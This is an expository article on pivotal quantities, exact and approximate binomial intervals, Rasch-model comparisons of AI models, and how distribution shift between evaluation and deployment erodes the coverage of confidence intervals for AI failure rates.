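# Pivotal quantities and confidence intervals for AI failure rates under distribution shift

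## Failure rates, confidence intervals and pivotal quantities

A pivotal quantity, or pivot, is a function of data and unknown parameters whose probability distribution does not depend on those parameters. Statisticians use pivots to construct confidence intervals. A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a method whose ranges contain the unknown parameter in a stated share of repeated experiments. The best-known pivot is Student's t-statistic, which yields an interval for the mean of a normal distribution even when the variance is unknown.

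Confidence intervals matter for artificial intelligence because developers use tests before release to estimate how often a model will fail afterwards. The developer chooses the inputs for such a test, or evaluation, but users choose them in deployment. Distribution shift is a difference in inputs or conditions of use between the two, and it can make an interval that is correct for the evaluation badly wrong for deployment.

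### Failure rate and coverage

Suppose that a grader, who may be a person or a second model, labels each response of a chatbot as a failure or not. For an input x, let h(x) be the probability that the response counts as a failure. This probability often lies strictly between 0 and 1, since language models usually pick their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. The failure rate is the average of h(x) over a distribution of inputs, with each input weighted by how common it is:

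R(Q) = Σ Q(x) h(x), summed over all inputs x.

Q is the evaluation distribution, the distribution of inputs and conditions in the test. Replacing Q with P, the deployment distribution, gives R(P), the failure rate in real use. A failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the distribution. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) adds that the observed rate also depends on the scoring rule, the threat model and the procedure for provoking failures, and that changing any of these changes the observed rate even when the model stays the same.

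An interval for R(Q) either contains the true value or misses it, so the "95%" describes the method that produces the interval. It refers to the method's coverage, which is the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the true value. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) write coverage as a function of the true rate p and the number of trials n. Since p is unknown, the coverage is also unknown unless it is the same at every p.

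A nuisance parameter is an unknown quantity that affects the data but is not the target of estimation. *Finite Sample Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* (2017) gives the standard example, the variance of a normal distribution when the target is the mean. It requires a valid confidence set to reach its stated coverage for every value of the target and every value of the nuisance parameter. Pivots are the classical way to meet this requirement.

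### From a pivot to an interval

Dawid (2020), in *Fiducial inference then and now*, defines a pivot as a function E of the data and the parameter, with a known distribution that does not depend on the parameter's value. One cannot compute E from the data alone, because it also depends on the unknown parameter. But since its distribution is known, one can find two cut-offs between which E falls 95% of the time, then solve that inequality for the parameter to get a 95% confidence interval. This works because the same cut-offs apply to every parameter value. For most other statistics, the cut-off changes with the parameter, and *Conformal Calibration of Statistical Confidence Sets* (2024) describes finding it as a key challenge in building confidence sets.

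Student's t shows how a nuisance parameter disappears. Imagine that an evaluator runs nine independent batches of prompts and records the percentage of failures in each, and that these percentages follow a normal distribution with unknown mean M and unknown standard deviation Σ. Let X̄ be the sample mean and S the sample standard deviation. Dawid starts from two simpler pivots. The ratio (X̄ − M)/Σ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n, and the distribution of S/Σ depends only on n. Neither gives an interval for M, since the first still contains Σ and the second does not contain M. Dividing the first by the second makes Σ cancel, and multiplying by √n leaves

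(X̄ − M) / (S/√n),

which follows Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. If the nine batches average 12% with a sample standard deviation of 3 points, the cut-offs are ±2.306 and the interval is 12 ± 2.306 × 3/√9, or 9.7% to 14.3%. Its coverage is exactly 95% whether the batches vary wildly or hardly at all, provided that they are normal and independent.

The other exact pivot comes from reliability engineering. Suppose that an AI agent runs continuously, that its failures are independent and occur at a constant rate λ per hour, and that the evaluator stops at the r-th failure, after T hours. The gaps between failures then have an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. Multiplying a gap by λ gives an exponential variable with mean 1, whatever the value of λ. The product λT is the sum of r such variables, so its distribution depends only on r. Twice this product, 2λT, follows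 a chi-square distribution with 2r degrees of freedom, which statisticians have long had in tables. PTC's *Confidence Intervals*, a software manual page, gives this result for tests that end at the r-th failure.

If a system fails five times in 10,000 hours, the calculation uses a chi-square variable with 10 degrees of freedom, which lies between 3.25 and 20.48 with probability 95%. Solving 3.25 ≤ 2λ × 10,000 ≤ 20.48 gives a rate between 1.6 and 10.2 failures per 10,000 hours. The interval extends further above the simple estimate of 5 than below it, as expected for a rate that cannot be negative.

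This calculation assumes a constant failure rate and depends on the stopping rule. Under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) engineering handbook that contains *What models and assumptions are typically made when Bayesian methods are used*, engineers can add up hours across machines, so two tools running for 500 hours each count the same as one running for 1,000. This is valid only if λ is the same for every hour. An agent that fails often for one customer and rarely for another has no single λ. The pivot accounts for not knowing λ's value, but not for λ varying between customers. The stopping rule matters because if the evaluator had decided in advance to stop after 10,000 hours, T would be fixed, 2λT would be a constant with no distribution, and the number of failures would be the random quantity.

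### Counting failures in a fixed number of tests

In most AI evaluations, as in that last case, the evaluator fixes the number of prompts, n, and counts the failures, X. If the trials are independent and share one failure probability p, X has a binomial distribution, and p equals R(Q) when the prompts are random draws from Q. The binomial model has no useful exact pivot for p.

Dawid describes a general recipe for a pivot, which is to evaluate the cumulative distribution function F of a statistic at its observed value. If the statistic is continuous, the result is uniform between 0 and 1 for every parameter value. The recipe does not work for a failure count X, because counts are discrete. With a single trial and failure rate p, F is 1 − p when the model succeeds and 1 when it fails. The probability of success is also 1 − p, so the distribution of F depends on p. No other function of X and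 p gives a usable pivot either. When p is very close to zero, X is almost certainly zero, so any such function takes one particular value with probability close to 1. If its distribution is the same for every p, it must take that value with certainty at every p, and a constant cannot produce an interval. Brown and colleagues note that the only way around this is to add randomness to the procedure, but then two analysts with identical data would report different intervals.

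C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson introduced another method in 1934, which inverts a test. It tests every candidate value of p and keeps those under which the observed count would be neither surprisingly high nor surprisingly low. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives the two equations for an observed count x. At the 95% level, the lower limit is the p at which x or more failures would have probability 2.5%, and the upper limit is the p at which x or fewer would have probability 2.5%. The coverage guarantee follows from the duality between tests and confidence sets, which *Optimization-based frequentist confidence intervals for functionals in constrained inverse problems* (2023) describes. The interval misses the true rate only when the test rejects that rate, which happens at most 5% of the time.

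Statisticians call the result the exact binomial interval. "Exact" means that the coverage guarantee holds at every sample size, not just for large n (*Exact, narrow and fast*, 2026). Actual coverage is usually above 95%, sometimes well above. Five failures in 10,000 independent trials give an exact interval of 1.6 to 11.7 per 10,000, slightly wider than the 1.6 to 10.2 above. The upper end is higher because a test of fixed length may have ended just before a sixth failure, whereas the earlier design ended at the fifth.

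Statisticians disagree about whether the guarantee justifies a longer interval. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless someone insists on the guarantee. Thulin finds that it is longer than the good approximate intervals by about 1/n on average, which is 1 percentage point with 100 trials and 0.03 points with 3,000. Thulin adds that some regulators demand exact intervals, and that the binomial model is unusual in often being literally true. That second point needs care when applied to AI failure counts, for reasons explained below.

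The approximate intervals rest on approximate pivots. The Wald interval, the one in most introductory textbooks, treats

(p̂ − p) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

as a standard normal variable, where p̂ = X/n is the observed rate. The Wilson interval puts the candidate p in place of p̂ under the square root. Wilson's ratio then has mean 0 and variance 1 at every p, and only its shape still depends on p. For large n the shape approaches the normal curve, but for rare failures the approach is slow. Brown and colleagues computed the coverage of the nominal 95% Wald interval at a true rate of 0.005. It climbs to 0.945 at n = 591 and drops to 0.792 at n = 592. The cause is a single outcome. With 592 trials, the interval for exactly one failure stops just short of 0.005, and exactly one failure is what happens about 15% of the time.

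With no failures, the Wald interval shrinks to the single point zero. With 180 failures in 180 trials, it would run from 100% to 100%, a claim of certainty, so *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting faults in text from language models, prefers Wilson intervals. But Wilson intervals can have low coverage when a test is expected to produce very few failures, as when developers test for rare and serious ones. Brown and colleagues calculated that their coverage in large samples falls to 0.838 when the expected number of failures in the whole test is about 0.18. At that rate, at least one failure occurs 16% of the time, and even one puts the lower end of the interval above the true failure rate.

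A clean test is where the exact method is simplest. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n. For 3,000 tests without a failure the bound is 0.0998%, or about 0.1%. Put the other way round, a model that fails once in a thousand times would still pass all 3,000 tests in about one evaluation out of twenty. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, it takes 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials to bring the bound under 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Each extra zero costs ten times as many tests. Published safety benchmarks are often much smaller: Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of a clean sheet on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts.

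Some authors report two-sided 95% intervals, which have a higher upper limit than a one-sided 95% bound because they leave only 2.5% in the upper tail. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) reports an interval of 0 to 11.6% for zero failures in 30 trials, whereas the one-sided bound would be 9.5%.

These calculations require independent trials and a correct choice of what counts as a trial. Benchmark prompts are often written from a shared template, and a model that handles one tends to handle the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. With groups of ten related prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective number of trials falls by a factor of 1.9, so 3,000 tests without a failure count as about 1,580, and the upper bound on the failure rate is nearer 0.19%. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in a binomial formula is a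 rough heuristic. Kaur's other example is Anthropic's published description of Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The exact interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

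### Ancillary statistics and conditional distributions

Writers on statistics sometimes confuse pivots with ancillary statistics. *Ancillarity*, by Lehmann and Scholz, defines an ancillary statistic as one whose distribution does not depend on the model's parameters. One can compute an ancillary statistic from the data alone, but not a pivot such as 2λT, which contains the unknown parameter λ. An ancillary statistic cannot produce an interval by itself because it contains no parameter to solve for.

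An ancillary statistic can identify which experiment actually took place. Lauritzen (2008), in *Ancillarity and Conditional Inference*, imagines tossing a coin to choose between a precise instrument, with standard deviation 1, and an old one, with standard deviation 10. The toss selects the precise instrument, and the reading is 4. If the true value is zero, the probability of a reading above 4 is an unremarkable 0.17 averaged over both instruments, but only 0.00003 given the instrument used. The outcome of the toss is ancillary, and conditioning on it (treating it as fixed) reverses the conclusion about whether the true value is zero.

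Conditioning can be harmful. Lehmann and Scholz point out that a random selection with known probabilities is ancillary, so anyone who always conditions on ancillary statistics would have to treat the selected sample as fixed and would lose most of the benefit of random selection. Similarly, in AI tests, when an evaluator draws prompts at random from a large pool, conditioning on the draw limits the conclusions to those prompts instead of the whole pool.

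The remaining idea is to use a conditional distribution that is free of the nuisance parameter. Suppose that two chatbots serve equal shares of the same traffic in a given week, and that chatbot A fails 12 times and chatbot B 4 times. The counts follow Poisson distributions, the usual model for rare events, with means cλ_A and cλ_B, where c is the unknown difficulty of that week's questions. Given the total of 16 failures, A's count is binomial with 16 trials and probability λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B), which does not depend on c. This distribution still depends on the ratio of the two rates, so A's count is not a pivot, but inverting tests as Clopper and Pearson did gives an interval for the ratio λ_A/λ_B from 0.9 to about 13. *Ancillary Statistics* (Ghosh, Reid and Fraser, 2010) mentions this use of conditioning, which reduces the data to the dimension of the parameter of interest. Conditioning can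 remove item difficulty in the same way in the Rasch model, where the log-odds of failure are the sum of a term for the AI model and a term for the test item.

With c removed, the interval compares the two chatbots but gives no information about how often either of them fails, because that depends on c.

### Two targets and two kinds of shift

A model's failure rate on a benchmark can mean two things, even before the model is deployed. Suppose a bank tests its chatbot on 400 stored questions. If the bank reruns those questions before every release and wants the failure rate on exactly that set, it has a fixed-benchmark target. If it treats the 400 as a sample of all the account questions that people could ask, and wants the failure rate over all those possible questions, it has a wider-population target. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey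 and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, formalises this distinction as benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the chatbot always fails on half of the 400 questions and never on the other half. A single run then gives the fixed-benchmark rate as exactly 50%, with no uncertainty. But the 400 questions are still only a sample of the wider population, for which the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 55%. Real models fall between these extremes. NIST's announcement *New Report* compares models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differ significantly only in benchmark accuracy. The simple average with its usual standard error gives valid intervals for the wider population but needlessly wide ones for the fixed benchmark.

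The wider population consists of questions similar to those in the test, but customers may ask different ones after deployment. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the chance of failure on each input stays the same. Suppose the bank's chatbot fails on 1% of questions about balances and 8% of questions about disputed payments. If the evaluation contains nine balance questions for every question about a disputed payment, the failure rate is 1.7%. If a wave of fraud then makes disputed payments half of all questions, the rate rises to 4.5%, although the chatbot answers each question as well as before.

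Kaur found such a difference in mix when comparing two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from a large collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, whereas the benchmarks imitate attackers. The benchmarks may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of those.

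Under conditional shift, the chance of failure changes for the same recorded input. If the bank connects its chatbot to a new document search, the chatbot might fail on "How do I block my card?" 5% of the time instead of 1%. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) measured a shift of this kind in coded features of responses, though not in failures. It put a single scenario to several chatbots 30 times under each of several conditions. For one feature, Claude's 95% interval was 0% to 11% in a condition that used the programming interface and 56% to 86% in one that used the chat interface. One scenario shows that such gaps can be very large, but not how common they are. Sometimes the tested system is not available to deploy. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, found that claims for a vendor's private, specialised version did not carry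 over to the general version that outside developers ship.

Whether a shift is covariate or conditional depends on what the evaluator records. If the evaluator records the interface and the attached tools with each input, moving from one interface to another changes the mix of inputs, which is a covariate shift. The same move is a conditional shift if only the user's words are recorded. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026), which studies sets of candidate answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one, accordingly defines validity for one fixed configuration separately from validity averaged over a mixture of configurations in deployment.

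All the guarantees above have the same form. The analyst assumes an evaluation model family, the set of probability distributions that the evaluation data could have come from: all normal distributions for Student's t, all constant rates for 2λT, all values of p for the exact binomial interval. The interval has its stated coverage whichever member of the family produced the data, but this invariance holds only within the family. The distribution of the evaluation data does not depend on R(P), the failure rate in deployment, so R(P) is not even one of the family's nuisance parameters. Kaur gives the example of a model that fails only on a certain group of inputs, which are vanishingly rare in the test and make up nearly all of deployment. Thousands of tests without a failure are then expected, and the bound on R(Q) is correct, yet R(P) is close to 1. An interval from an evaluation is guaranteed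 to cover the deployment rate only under some further assumption that links P to Q. The remaining questions are which assumptions are enough, how much wider they make the interval, and whether they hold for real models in use.

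## Removing benchmark difficulty from a comparison of models

When two models answer the same benchmark, the difficulty of each question is a nuisance parameter, so a benchmark with 400 questions has 400 nuisance parameters. Under the Rasch model, these difficulties cancel whatever their values, so we can compute an exact interval for the difference between the two models.

### How the difficulties cancel

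The idea comes from educational testing. Georg Rasch counted the mistakes that children made when reading texts aloud. He assumed that each count followed a Poisson distribution, with a mean equal to a factor for the child times a factor for the text. In *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (1961), he showed that, given a child's total number of mistakes, how they divide among the texts does not depend on the child's reading ability, because the child's factor cancels. The difficulty of a week's questions cancelled in the same way in the comparison of two chatbots above.

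The Rasch model is his counterpart for tests marked right or wrong. Written for failures, it is

log( p_mi / (1 − p_mi) ) = α_m + δ_i,

where p_mi is the probability that model m fails item i. The quantity p/(1 − p) is the odds of failure, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The term α_m is larger for models that fail more, and δ_i is larger for harder items.

Suppose that models A and B each answer item i once, and that for a given item their outcomes are independent. The probability that only A fails is p_Ai(1 − p_Bi), and the probability that only B fails is p_Bi(1 − p_Ai). Dividing one by the other gives A's odds of failure over B's:

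exp(α_A + δ_i) / exp(α_B + δ_i) = exp(α_A − α_B).

The odds ratio ψ, which is model A's odds of failing an item divided by the other model's, does not depend on the item's difficulty δ_i. For every item that exactly one model failed, the probability that it was A is therefore ψ/(1 + ψ).

For example, let ψ be 2. On an easy item that B fails 1% of the time, A fails 1.98% of the time, and exactly one of them fails in about 3% of attempts. On a hard item that B fails 90% of the time, A fails 94.7% of the time, and exactly one of them fails in about 14% of attempts. On both items, when only one model fails, that model is A two times out of three.

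If exactly one model fails on 60 items of a benchmark, and that model is A on 40 of them, the estimate of ψ is 40/20 = 2. Given the total of 60, A's count is binomial with probability ψ/(1 + ψ). The exact binomial interval for this probability runs from 0.533 to 0.783. Converting its limits to odds gives an interval for ψ from 1.14 to 3.61. McNemar's test (1947) uses the same two counts to test whether ψ is 1. Its statistic is (|40 − 20| − 1)²/60 = 6.02, with a p-value of about 0.014.

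Epidemiologists do this calculation when they match each patient with a similar person who does not have the disease. *Classical Methods of Analysis of Matched Data*, a textbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), works through the records of 63 women with endometrial cancer. Each had a matched control of about the same age and the same marital status in the same retirement community. In 29 pairs only the patient had taken oestrogen, and in 3 pairs only the control had. The other 31 pairs, in which both women or neither had taken it, do not affect the estimate. The odds ratio is 29/3, or 9.7, with an exact 95% interval from 3.0 to 49.6. A normal approximation gives 2.8 to 39.7, whose upper limit is much too low. IARC recommends exact binomial probabilities for the test when either count is below about ten, which will often happen when both models rarely fail.

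As in the earlier comparison of two chatbots, A's count is not a pivot, but the interval covers ψ at least 95% of the time for every value of ψ and every set of difficulties. This holds for each possible number of items on which the models differ, so it also holds on average over those numbers. *On the sampling interpretation of confidence intervals and hypothesis tests* (1996) makes a similar point about large-sample intervals of this kind, which stay valid whether one treats the nuisance parameters as fixed or as random draws. For a benchmark, the choice between a fixed-benchmark target and a wider-population target therefore does not matter for ψ, which is the same for both under the Rasch model.

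The method extends to more than two models if one conditions on how many of them failed each item. If exactly one of three models failed, the probability that it was A is

exp(α_A) / [exp(α_A) + exp(α_B) + exp(α_C)].

In general, each possible set of failing models gets a weight equal to the exponential of the sum of its α terms. The probability of a particular set is its weight divided by the total weight of all sets of the same size. The item's difficulty multiplies the weights of all sets of that size by the same factor, so it cancels. Multiplying the probabilities over all items gives the conditional likelihood, which contains the model terms and no item terms. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a textbook on evaluating AI systems, credits the statistician Erling Andersen with the theory of estimation from this likelihood.

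Rasch also conditioned on both the number of failures for each model and the number for each item. All tables of results with the same totals are then equally probable, whatever the models' abilities and the items' difficulties. This makes it possible to test the Rasch model without estimating either.

### Estimating every difficulty instead

Estimating all the model and item terms together by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed results most probable, gives a badly wrong result when there are two models and one answer from each. For an item that exactly one model failed, the best-fitting difficulty makes the two fitted failure probabilities add up to 1. A failed 40 of the 60 such items, so the fitted probabilities must be 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. The corresponding odds are 2 and 1/2, so the estimated odds ratio is 4 instead of 2. IARC's *Conditional Logistic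 Regression for Matched Sets* attributes to Andersen the general result that the joint estimate is always the square of the correct one. On the log-odds scale, the estimated difference between the models converges to twice the true difference.

Adding items does not help, because each new item brings another unknown difficulty and only two answers from which to estimate it. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described this problem in 1948. *Accuracy of Rasch Model Item Parameter Estimation* explains that the usual proofs that maximum likelihood converges to the truth assume a fixed number of parameters. Ghosh (1995) proved in *Inconsistent maximum likelihood estimators for the Rasch model* that the estimates do not converge to the truth in this model as the number of nuisance parameters grows.

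Collecting more answers per item reduces the bias in joint estimation. IARC reports calculations for matched sets with several patients and several controls, which correspond to running each model several times on each item. With two of each, joint estimation turns a true odds ratio of 2 into about 2.5. With ten of each, the estimate is still about 4% too high for a true ratio of 2 and about 15% too high for a true ratio of 10.

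Supporters of joint estimation argue that a simple correction is enough. *The Efficacy of Unconditional [Joint] Maximum Likelihood Bias Correction* defends multiplying the estimates by (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of items that each person answered. In a comparison of AI models, the roles of people and items are reversed, so K is the number of answers to each item. When K is 2, the correction halves the log-odds difference, exactly as required. It also works well for two runs of each model, where K is 4. If the true odds ratio is 2, the correction implies an uncorrected estimate of 2 to the power 4/3, or 2.52, in line with IARC's calculation.

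*Estimation bias correction*, in the manual for the widely used Rasch program Winsteps, acknowledges the doubling but says that the bias is usually smaller than the standard error in practice. That argument is reasonable for school tests, where each pupil answers dozens of questions. It is weaker when a few AI models each answer thousands of questions once, because adding questions reduces the standard error but not the bias.

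In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) used joint estimation to measure the difficulty of test items for harmful requests, needless refusals and other behaviours from the responses of nine reference models. Marginal estimation, which treats the models' abilities as draws from a distribution, ranked the items almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.991. But a rank correlation cannot detect the Neyman–Scott bias, since doubling every difference leaves the order unchanged. The better safeguard is that each model answered each item 40 times, giving 360 answers per item. The correction factor is therefore 359/360, and the bias should be negligible.

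### From an odds ratio to a failure rate

The interval from 1.1 to 3.6, like the earlier one for the chatbots' weekly failures, contains no information about how often either model fails. Suppose the bank described earlier tests two chatbots on its 400 questions, and the first alone fails 40 questions while the second alone fails 20, as before. If both chatbots pass 330 of the other questions and both fail 10, their failure rates on the benchmark are 12.5% and 7.5%. If both pass 40 and both fail 300, the rates are 85% and 80%. The interval for ψ is the same in each case because it depends only on the 60 questions on which the chatbots had different results.

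Turning ψ into a failure rate requires the difficulties again. If B fails an item with probability p, then A fails it with probability

ψp / (1 − p + ψp).

If ψ is 2, a failure rate of 1% becomes about 2%, but 30% becomes about 46%. The 46% is very uncertain because of sampling error in ψ, whose limits of 1.14 and 3.61 give failure rates for A of 33% and 61%.

Averaging over items of different difficulty causes a further problem. The table below assumes that ψ is exactly 2 on every item.

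| Items | B's failure rate | A's failure rate | Difference, in points | Ratio of failure rates | Odds ratio from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All easy | 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 1.98 | 2 |
| All moderate | 30% | 46.2% | 16.2 | 1.54 | 2 |
| All hard | 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 1.05 | 2 |
| Half easy, half hard | 45.5% | 48.4% | 2.9 | 1.06 | 1.12 |

In the last row, the odds ratio is 2 on every item but 1.12 for the benchmark as a whole. Anyone who calculates an odds ratio from two published overall failure rates gets this pooled value, which changes with the mix of items even when neither model changes. For the bank's two possible benchmarks, the pooled odds ratios are 1.76 and 1.42, although the count of 40 to 20 gives an odds ratio of 2 for both.

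*Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example of the same effect. In a hypothetical trial, a treatment has an odds ratio of 0.167 among women and 0.166 among men, yet the odds ratio for everyone together is 0.26. The treated and untreated groups contain the same proportions of women and men, so imbalance between the groups does not explain the difference. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible, which means that the overall value need not be a weighted average of the subgroup values. It can even lie outside their range, as it does here.

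### The dispute over item-free comparisons

Rasch held that a comparison between two people should not depend on which test items they answer or who else takes the test, and he set matching requirements for comparisons between items. He later called this property "specific objectivity". His followers compare it with temperature, which should be the same on a mercury thermometer as on an alcohol one. Truong and Koyejo write that specific objectivity would let evaluators compare two AI models that had answered different parts of a benchmark, provided that all the items had known difficulties on one scale.

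The claim depends on the model being correct. *Objectivity, Units of Measurement and Zeroes*, a short defence of Rasch's position, presents item-free comparison as a property of any data that fit the Rasch model. The Rasch school discards items that do not fit, on the grounds that they do not measure the same thing as the rest. Some practical evidence supports being suspicious of such items. Truong and Koyejo describe how nine AI benchmarks were screened for questions that did not match the model's predictions. Experts judged up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions to be invalid, for reasons such as a wrong answer key.

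Critics reply that a statistical model should describe the data, and that good items often differ in discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success changes with ability. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use a model that multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a separate factor for each item. The difficulty still cancels when comparing two models, A and B, on the same item, but the factor does not. If A's odds of failing are 2 times B's on an item with a factor of 1, they are 4 times B's on an item with a factor of 2, and 1.41 times B's on an item with a factor of 0.5. When only one of the two fails, it is A 80% of the time on the item with a factor of 2 and 59% of the time on the item with a factor of 0.5. The comparison therefore depends on which items the benchmark contains.

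Interactions between models and items are a more serious problem, since they can reverse the result. Suppose the count of 40 to 20 came from two kinds of question. On disputed payments, only chatbot A failed 35 times and only chatbot B failed 5 times. On account balances, the counts were 5 and 15. If a benchmark had the same number of questions on disputed payments but five times as many on balances, the expected counts would be 60 failures by A alone and 80 by B alone. The estimated odds ratio would fall from 2 to 0.75, making B look worse than A.

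If the questions are independent draws from some population, the original interval from 1.1 to 3.6 is still valid in this case for the probability that only A fails divided by the probability that only B fails, with each probability averaged over that population. This does not require the Rasch model, and it holds even if each chatbot always gives the same answer when a question is repeated, so that all the randomness comes from the choice of questions. The Rasch model is needed for the further claim that the ratio would be the same for a different mix of questions.

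Discarding the items that do not fit can make that claim true for the remaining items, but it also narrows the claim. Customers will still ask the kinds of question that the evaluator removed. Rasch required comparisons to be independent of the items only within a given class of items, and his argument does not ensure that the questions people ask in deployment belong to that class.

Some evaluations rely on a stronger assumption than equal discrimination. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 language models on questions in English and 13 other languages. They assumed that translation does not change an item's difficulty, so the difficulty cancels from the difference between a model's log-odds of success on the same item in two languages. On questions that required no local cultural knowledge, the models' log-odds of success averaged 0.79 higher in English,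 an odds ratio of about 2.2. But if an awkward translation makes a question harder in Telugu, the method counts the extra difficulty as a weakness of the model in Telugu.

Tutz (2024), in *Invariance of comparisons*, shows that the difficulties cancel in any model where the chance of success is a fixed, strictly increasing function of ability minus difficulty. That function could be a cumulative normal curve instead of Rasch's logistic curve. The Rasch model is therefore not the only one that separates people from items, contrary to a common belief. But the other models lack the exact conditional distribution that gave the interval for ψ, so Tutz constructs a different estimator and finds its standard errors by resampling the data.

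The other belief, which Tutz calls a misinterpretation, is that conditional estimates of item difficulty do not depend on which people took the test. People's abilities do not appear in the formula for these estimates, but they still affect how accurate the estimates are. In simulations with 80 people and six items, Tutz estimated difficulties from pairs of items, using only the people who got exactly one of the two right. The average error was 0.290 when the group had a wide range of abilities and 0.452 when most abilities were high.

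Benchmark items affect a comparison of AI models in the same way. If ψ is 2 and B fails each item 30% of the time, it takes about 124 items to find 60 on which exactly one model fails. If B fails each item only 1% of the time, finding 60 takes about 2,040 items.

### Which comparisons carry over to other inputs

Medical researchers meet a similar problem when they apply a trial's result to patients unlike those who took part. Colnet and colleagues studied which measures of a treatment's effect are easiest to carry over. In one of their examples, a treatment for high blood pressure reduced the risk of stroke. Without treatment, 15 of every 1,000 low-risk patients had a stroke, compared with 200 of every 1,000 moderate-risk patients. The treatment multiplied both risks by 0.6, so the risk ratio was the same in both groups. But the risk difference was 0.6 percentage points in the low-risk group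 and 8 points in the moderate-risk group, and the odds ratios were 0.60 and 0.55, respectively.

A constant risk ratio is easy to apply to a new mix of patients, but nothing guarantees that it will be constant. In general, Colnet and colleagues favour the risk difference because of how it averages. For two AI models, let h_A(x) and h_B(x) be their probabilities of failure on input x. The difference between their failure rates in deployment is

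R_A(P) − R_B(P) = Σ P(x) [h_A(x) − h_B(x)].

An analyst who knows the difference between the two models' failure rates on each type of input can calculate the overall difference in deployment by weighting these differences by how common each type is there. Properties of the input that raise or lower both models' failure rates by the same amount cancel out. The ratio of failure rates is also a weighted average of the ratios for each type, but the weights depend on how often B fails on each type, so the analyst needs those rates as well. The odds ratio can't be calculated as such an average, so the analyst has to find both models' failure rates for every type of input, average each model's rates over the deployment mix, and calculate the odds ratio from those averages.

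The advantage of the risk difference depends on how the two models differ. Suppose model A is model B with an added filter that catches 40% of failures, whatever the input. The ratio of A's failure rate to B's is then 0.6 on every benchmark, but the difference between the rates is larger where B fails more often. If instead A is B with a faulty tool that spoils 2% of otherwise good responses, the ratio of A's success rate to B's is 0.98 on every benchmark. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this kind of harm with Russian roulette, which gives everyone who would otherwise have survived the same chance of death.

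Under the Rasch model, only the odds ratio is constant across difficulty levels. In the table above, the risk difference rises from 1 point on easy items to 16 on moderate ones, then falls to about 5 on hard ones. To apply the risk difference to deployment, an analyst must therefore know how difficult the new inputs are.

Even when one model's failure rate is known, the other's still depends on how the chance of failure varies across inputs. Suppose that B is already in use and fails on 10% of inputs, that A is its planned successor, and that A's odds of failure are exactly twice B's on every input in deployment. If B has the same 10% chance of failing on every input, A's failure rate will be 18.2%. If B almost always fails on a tenth of inputs and almost never on the rest, A's rate will be barely above 10%. Every other pattern gives a rate between these two. If the odds ratio ψ were instead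 3.61, the upper limit of its interval, A's failure rate could be as high as 28.6%.

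## What a change of inputs does to a valid interval

The confidence interval from an evaluation is centred at or near the observed failure rate, and it narrows around the evaluation rate R(Q) as the test grows. If the deployment rate R(P) differs from R(Q), the interval from a large enough test will almost never contain R(P), even if the evaluator has calculated everything correctly.

### How fast coverage falls

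Take the bank's chatbot again, with failure rates of 1% on balances and 8% on disputed payments. Suppose that disputed payments make up one question in seven in the evaluation but two in seven in deployment. The failure rate is then 2% in the evaluation and 3% in deployment. The evaluator runs n independent tests and reports the usual approximate 95% interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is

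s = √(R(Q)(1 − R(Q))/n),

or 0.14/√n in this case. The interval contains R(P) when the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of R(P), but the observed rate varies around R(Q). Let b be the gap between the two rates in standard errors, |R(P) − R(Q)|/s. For large n, the coverage of the deployment rate is approximately

Φ(1.96 − b) − Φ(−1.96 − b),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If there is no gap, b is 0 and the formula gives 95%. If the gap is fixed, b grows in proportion to √n and coverage falls towards zero.

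| Number of tests | Half-width of the interval, in points | b | Coverage of the 3% deployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.23 | 1.60 | 64% |
| 2,000 | 0.61 | 3.19 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 7.14 | less than 0.001% |

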